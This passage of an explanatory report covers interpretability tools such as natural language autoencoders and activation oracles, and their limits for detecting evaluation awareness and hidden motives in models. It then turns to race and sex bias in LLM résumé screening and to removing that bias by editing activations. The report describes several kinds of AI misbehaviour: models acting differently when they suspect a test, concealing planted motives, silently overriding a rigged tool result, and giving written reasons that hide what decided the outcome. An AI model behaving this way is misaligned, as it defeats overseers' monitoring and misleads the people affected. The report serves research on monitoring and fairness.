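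- When Claude rewrote eleven sets of test questions to sound more like real requests, the signs became rarer or stayed about as common, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that these checks can't distinguish a belief about being tested from something simpler. All three results would be the same if the activation only recorded that a question looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but it matters less to a developer, because a model that responds differently to artificial-looking questions would also produce misleading test results.

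The percentages are rough, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test. They also call the threshold for counting a conversation, one description in 50, arbitrary. Two of 50 real coding sessions met that threshold, and both were about designing tests. In the blackmail scenario, the method missed cases, finding fewer signs of suspicion than appeared in the model's written reasoning.

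*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the two options reversed, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. An NLA isn't asked a question, so a mention of testing in its description is somewhat stronger evidence that the model believes it is being tested than an oracle's answer to a leading question.

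### Invented details, false confidence and blind spots

NLA descriptions can contain false claims. For the rabbit rhyme, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean history, the description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right more often about the general theme than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens. More training didn't reduce the share of false claims.

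A reader can catch the NLA inventing a jacket by checking the text, but has nothing to check an invented motive against. So Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find in other ways.

NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running one on every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore can't use NLAs to monitor a model throughout its training, and has to choose which parts of a long conversation to read.

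These tools would be more helpful if they indicated when their answers were uncertain. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 questions for each method and oracle. An oracle is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. When the researchers asked the oracles to state their confidence as a number, the numbers were useless. One oracle gave 100 for practically every answer, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

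Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In one example, the secret word was "blue", and the oracle claimed 100% confidence in both the right answer and a wrong one, but it gave the right answer in 75% of its attempts and the wrong one in only 10%. Giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words helped even more, and raised one oracle's accuracy from about 22% to 59%. But in the most important case, when an auditor is looking for an unknown motive, there is no such list, as Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge.

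Another study found a more worrying fault. One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a suspicious model if it trains on that model's activations. In July 2026 Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, reported the opposite. They trained versions of the small open model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on these versions. This is how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word, for models that gave hints freely:

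| What the oracle had trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, which hides nothing | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on "leaf" could still name "moon" but tended to miss "leaf". A linear probe could still find "leaf" inside the oracle, and when the researchers removed the effects of training from some of its middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle still had the information an auditor would want, but had learned to leave it out.

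The study covers one small model, five words and one training method, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints. It tested oracles, so it doesn't show that NLAs have such blind spots. But an NLA also starts as a copy of the model it describes, and in the hidden-motive audit that model had learned not to disclose its motive. The NLA still revealed the motive in some runs. When a description leaves something out, readers can't tell from the description whether the model's activations contained the missing information.

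### Checking one opaque system with another

The study of Opus 4.6 used several Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the first stage of training, and two copies of Opus 4.6 became the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims in the descriptions were true. In the audit of the hidden motive, Sonnet 4.6 investigated and Opus 4.6 graded its reports. Because these models are related, they may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

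Researchers checked some of the automated grading by hand. Two of them graded 186 descriptions for signs that the model recognized a test, and agreed with the automated grader on 97%. Two also graded 22 audit reports and adjusted the automated grader's instructions until it matched their verdicts. These checks show that the graders read the descriptions as a person would, but not that the descriptions are true.

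A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is right about what goes on inside the model, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the score is still the main criterion that users of NLAs apply. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts. One names the kind of word that triggers the activation, such as "unfortunately", and the other gives its purpose, which is to make bad news sound gentler. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the second part could be missing or false without making the score noticeably worse.

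*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the text means what a reader takes it to mean. Suppose a verbaliser always swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and its reconstructor had learned to interpret them in the same reversed sense. The reconstructor would rebuild every activation exactly as well as before, but the descriptions would mislead everyone who read them. The tests with paraphrases and French make such a code unlikely in Anthropic's NLAs, but that evidence is separate from the reconstruction score.

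The best results were credible because they could be checked against something other than the NLA's own text. The Russian answers could be checked against the training data, and the hidden motive was known because other researchers had planted it. In another case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph, which is produced by a different method, also showed this.

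People rely on opaque instruments in other fields too, and they can test a new thermometer in melting ice without knowing how it works. The planted motive and the secret words likewise give researchers a known answer to check NLAs against. But Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers want NLAs mainly for finding hidden goals and deception in ordinary models, where there is no planted answer. This makes the advice to confirm a description independently hard to follow in the cases where researchers most want to use NLAs.

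### Do the descriptions help predict what a model will do?

Without correct answers to check a description against, researchers can test whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published such a test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* on 21 August 2026. Several of them had helped to develop activation oracles or NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want these methods to do badly.

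They began with mistakes and oddities that models produce in everyday use. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 model said that a function would return the numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when an investigating program changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts.

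The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In some runs Claude saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, or when the researchers looked for better ways to use them.

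The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report in the full paper that, among changes that altered the behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. For example, a description might mention the words "max" and "min" and a number range without saying that one had led to the other.

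This is a strong reason not to use such a description to explain a decision. However, most of the behaviours in the test were simple, and concealment may leave clearer signs in a model's activations than a coding mistake does. The researchers still think the tools can be useful, but conclude that claims about causes based on them "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They apply this to Anthropic's own safety reports, which have said, for instance, that a model saw breaking a restriction as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction, and the descriptions are weak evidence that it would have.

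Denamganaï found a similar weakness in October with NLAs for two smaller models. A language model had to tell the true account of a conversation from several false ones that differed in one or two details. When it read the NLA's description, it scored 12 for one model and about 25 for the other, on a scale where 0 is its performance without relevant evidence and 100 is perfect. It scored 92–100 when it read the conversation itself. Readers of the descriptions could often tell which conversation a description belonged to, but not which details were right.

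That comparison favours the conversation, which contains the answers. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't show. A linear probe found this in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Better training has fixed some of these problems but not others. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that four changes made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave NLAs access to more layers and earlier tokens, and briefly rewarded true claims and penalised false ones at the end of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they had earlier applied the reward throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid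 mistakes by being vague.

They also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstruction score kept improving. None of their changes helped an NLA reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

Another of their results applies directly to systems that assess people. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, either from an essay in English or from only an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations as it read the essay. With almost every wording of the question they tried, the model did better with the descriptions. The same was true when it guessed a blogger's age. The model's activations contained information about the writers that it could not give when asked directly.

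A language model that rates job applications could likewise detect an applicant's age or origin without mentioning it. An NLA might alert the employer to this, though it would also raise some false alarms. It could not show that age or origin had affected the rating. Showing that would still require an experiment that changes the application or the model's activations.

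## Reducing race and sex bias in résumé screening by editing a model's internals

An employer who suspects that a language model takes race or sex into account can change the application or the model's activations and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did both in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They put different names on the same résumés and found that several well-known models treated the applicants differently. Editing the activations of the models they had full access to removed most of the difference.

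### One résumé, several names

The researchers used up to 120 real résumés from information technology. They made several versions of each, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). They gave a language model one version at a time and asked it whether the company should interview the applicant.

The main models were three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four that anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B and three versions of Google's Gemma).

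Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned that favouring historically disadvantaged groups would cause legal trouble, just as discriminating against them would. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions work, and with simple prompts they worked here too. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. These are the gaps in interview rates by race, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions:

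| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 for Black applicants | 11.6 for Black applicants | 0.6 for white applicants |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.7 for white applicants | 10.3 for Black applicants | 0.2 for Black applicants |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 for Black applicants | 3.8 for Black applicants | 0.5 for Black applicants |
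| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 for Black applicants | 2.1 for Black applicants | 0.5 for white applicants |

With Meta's details, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap almost vanished when they had to write a short reason first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted these changes. Whenever realistic details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, though the gap by sex was usually smaller.

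The same gap in acceptance rates matters more when few applicants are accepted. With one of the instructions and the top-10% rule, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of white applicants. The gap is only about six percentage points, but the rate for white applicants is half that for Black applicants, which fails the four-fifths test.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps. They deleted it, but the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir.

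### Moving every applicant to the same neutral value

The remedy relies on a direction in the model's activations that tracks race, and another that tracks sex. Karvonen and Marks found the direction for race like this:

1. They gave the model short invented cases, such as hiring and credit decisions, that were about either a Black or a white person.
2. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scaled the whole list to a length of 1. This gave the direction u.
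3. They calculated where each group's average lies along u. The neutral value b is halfway between the two.

When the model reads a résumé, a program changes each activation v at every token and layer:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), v is (3, 4) and b is 2. The position is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is 3 above the neutral value. The program therefore subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and gets (1.2, 1.6). A second applicant shows what the edit leaves alone:

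| | Activation before | Position before | Activation after | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |
| Second applicant | (1, 3) | 3 | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 |

Both applicants now have the same position along the race direction, but their activations still differ. The edit leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged, which should include most of what the model represents about their qualifications. The program makes the same kind of change for sex.

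The midpoint between the two groups is a safer target than zero because it is close to values the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried the simpler edit of setting everyone's position to zero, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

### How much bias was left, and what the edit cost

After editing, the average gap was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. These averages somewhat understate the remaining bias, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. With one instruction, the edited Mistral model favoured white applicants by 3.2 points, and with another it favoured Black applicants by 1.8. The largest gap with a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women. Each group had about 220 applications, so that gap represents 12 decisions, and a gap under 1 point represents one or two. The sample is too small to show that the bias is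 gone, but the improvement on gaps of 10 points or more is clear.

A harder test replaced the names with a mention of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, and the edit reduced this to below 2.5. The edit came from invented cases that had nothing to do with these colleges, so its success suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, and not only to other things a college can suggest, such as prestige. The edit also overshot slightly, leaving Gemma 3 12B favouring the mostly white colleges by about 2 points.

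Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to measure how much the edits reduced the models' general ability. Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points, Gemma 2's by 0.5 and Gemma 3 27B's by 1.1. Gemma 3 12B's score fell the most, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Correcting the bias doesn't explain this rise, although Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause of such changes. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black applicants, so removing only the difference should have produced a rate between the two. Mistral's rate fell to 33%, slightly below its earlier rate for either group. The edit thus made Gemma more lenient towards everyone and Mistral stricter. Nobody hired these applicants, so the experiment can't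 show whether the edited models chose better or worse people.

Readers raised two further objections to the post *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, which presents the results. One reader noted that the prompts included a lot about the company but almost nothing about the job, while real job adverts mostly list requirements. The reply was that the résumés varied so much that few would have suited any specific job. Another reader asked whether further training could have removed the bias just as well, and the reply was that nobody had tested this. The experiment therefore shows that editing works better than instructions, but not that it is the best method.

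### Written reasons that leave out race and sex

In some of the tests, the models gave a reason for each decision. Karvonen and Marks searched these reasons for words about race and sex and also had GPT-4o read them. Even where interview rates clearly differed by race or sex, they found no reason that mentioned either.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, accepted Black applicants and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name, but its reasoning about them never acknowledged race or sex.

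One of the 63 belonged to an engineer with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model granted an interview because "the core IT skills are transferable". When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the same applicant for an outdated résumé format, a mainly military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. The model had identified the same weaknesses in Williams's résumé but did not reject her for them.

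If the employer sent Baker this reason, he would find nothing to correct, because he does lack experience at a modern technology company. He might spend months trying to get some. He would need to see the decision on Williams to discover that his name may have mattered. An employer that answers requests for explanations by forwarding what the model wrote could therefore mislead applicants without telling them anything false about their résumés.

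*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés. It found gaps of 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and applicants with Black-sounding names, and most of the models' stated reasons did not mention race or sex. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning an attribute does not prove that it influenced the decision, because on loan applications Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

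Requiring a model to give a reason doesn't make its decision fairer. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge applicants, both with and without giving a short explanation. The differences between groups were slightly larger on average when the models gave an explanation, though they shrank for some models.

### Newer models and different tests

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now old. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from 2023 to 2026 on about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points, a little more than human recruiters had in a large field experiment. No later model significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March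 2026, showed no gap by race or sex.

This is encouraging, but the prompts didn't describe the company's culture or ask for only the best candidates. The models in the earlier experiment had also looked fair until the researchers added such details.

The name changed GPT-3.5's decision in 1,396 pairs, and in 443 of these the model accepted the Black applicant and rejected the white one, against its general tendency. A single pair, such as Williams and Baker, is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the evidence of bias comes from the pattern across many pairs.

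The direction of the bias may come partly from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares 20 models that had this training with nine that had only learned to predict text. The instruction-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones. The other models favored the same groups, but less strongly. Several readers of the post suggested that AI companies had tried to prevent bias against women and minorities and had overcorrected. The results fit that suggestion but don't show what the companies intended.

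Other researchers found no overall gap. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant difference in hiring rates by race or sex. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open models with surnames from different Indian castes and found no significant difference overall. But an individual applicant's score could still change sharply with the surname. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy.

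The design of a test can also create a gap. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made nine models choose between equally qualified applicants. One comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but when the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so for at least 94% of the pairs. This is a good reason to distrust forced comparisons, but Karvonen and Marks avoided them by having their models judge one applicant at a time.

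Models don't always favour women and minorities. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that models tended to favour Chinese and white men over Malay and Indian women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for each applicant, and the estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher. Part of this gap came from stereotyped wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But in some models, a man's name and pronouns raised the estimate even when the wording was the same. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that pay recommendations favour men and that anti-bias instructions don't reliably help. An employer that checked only interview decisions could miss a pay bias in the opposite direction.

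### Where editing falls short

Someone has to choose which attribute to edit before looking for its direction. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and sex, and treated each as having two groups. They did not test age, the basis of the collective action against Workday. Their edit would probably not help disabled applicants either, whom the 20 models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* selected 6% less often.

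A wider search for biases can help. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest attributes that might matter and then tested each one automatically. They found that one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. But their program can't find a bias if the language model doesn't suggest the relevant attribute.

Fixing one bias can also make another worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that one kind of internal edit reduced race and sex bias but increased education-related bias by 75.5%. Anyone who edits a model therefore has to retest it for bias on other attributes, including those that showed no problem before.

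Traits related to race or sex may also remain. Chen and Xiao removed names and gave every résumé the same language entry, but models still identified the intended ethnic background in 76% of cases from details such as community work and hobbies. The college test suggests that editing can neutralise some of these clues. But editing can't help when the model penalises the trait itself. For example, if a model marks down anyone with a gap in employment, women who stopped work to raise children will lose out even if the model doesn't detect their sex.

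The edit also requires access to the model's weights and the ability to change its activations as it runs, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not edit them. As with tracing, an employer that rents such a model would need the developer's help, though it can still test for bias itself by submitting the same résumé under different names.

Finally, the edit doesn't explain any decision. Karvonen and Marks found the directions by subtracting averages, without working out how a model gets from a name to a yes or no. If an employer used an edited model and published good test results, Todd Baker would have better grounds to believe that his race and sex had not counted against him. But if the model rejected him, he would know no more about why, and its written reason could still leave out what decided the outcome.
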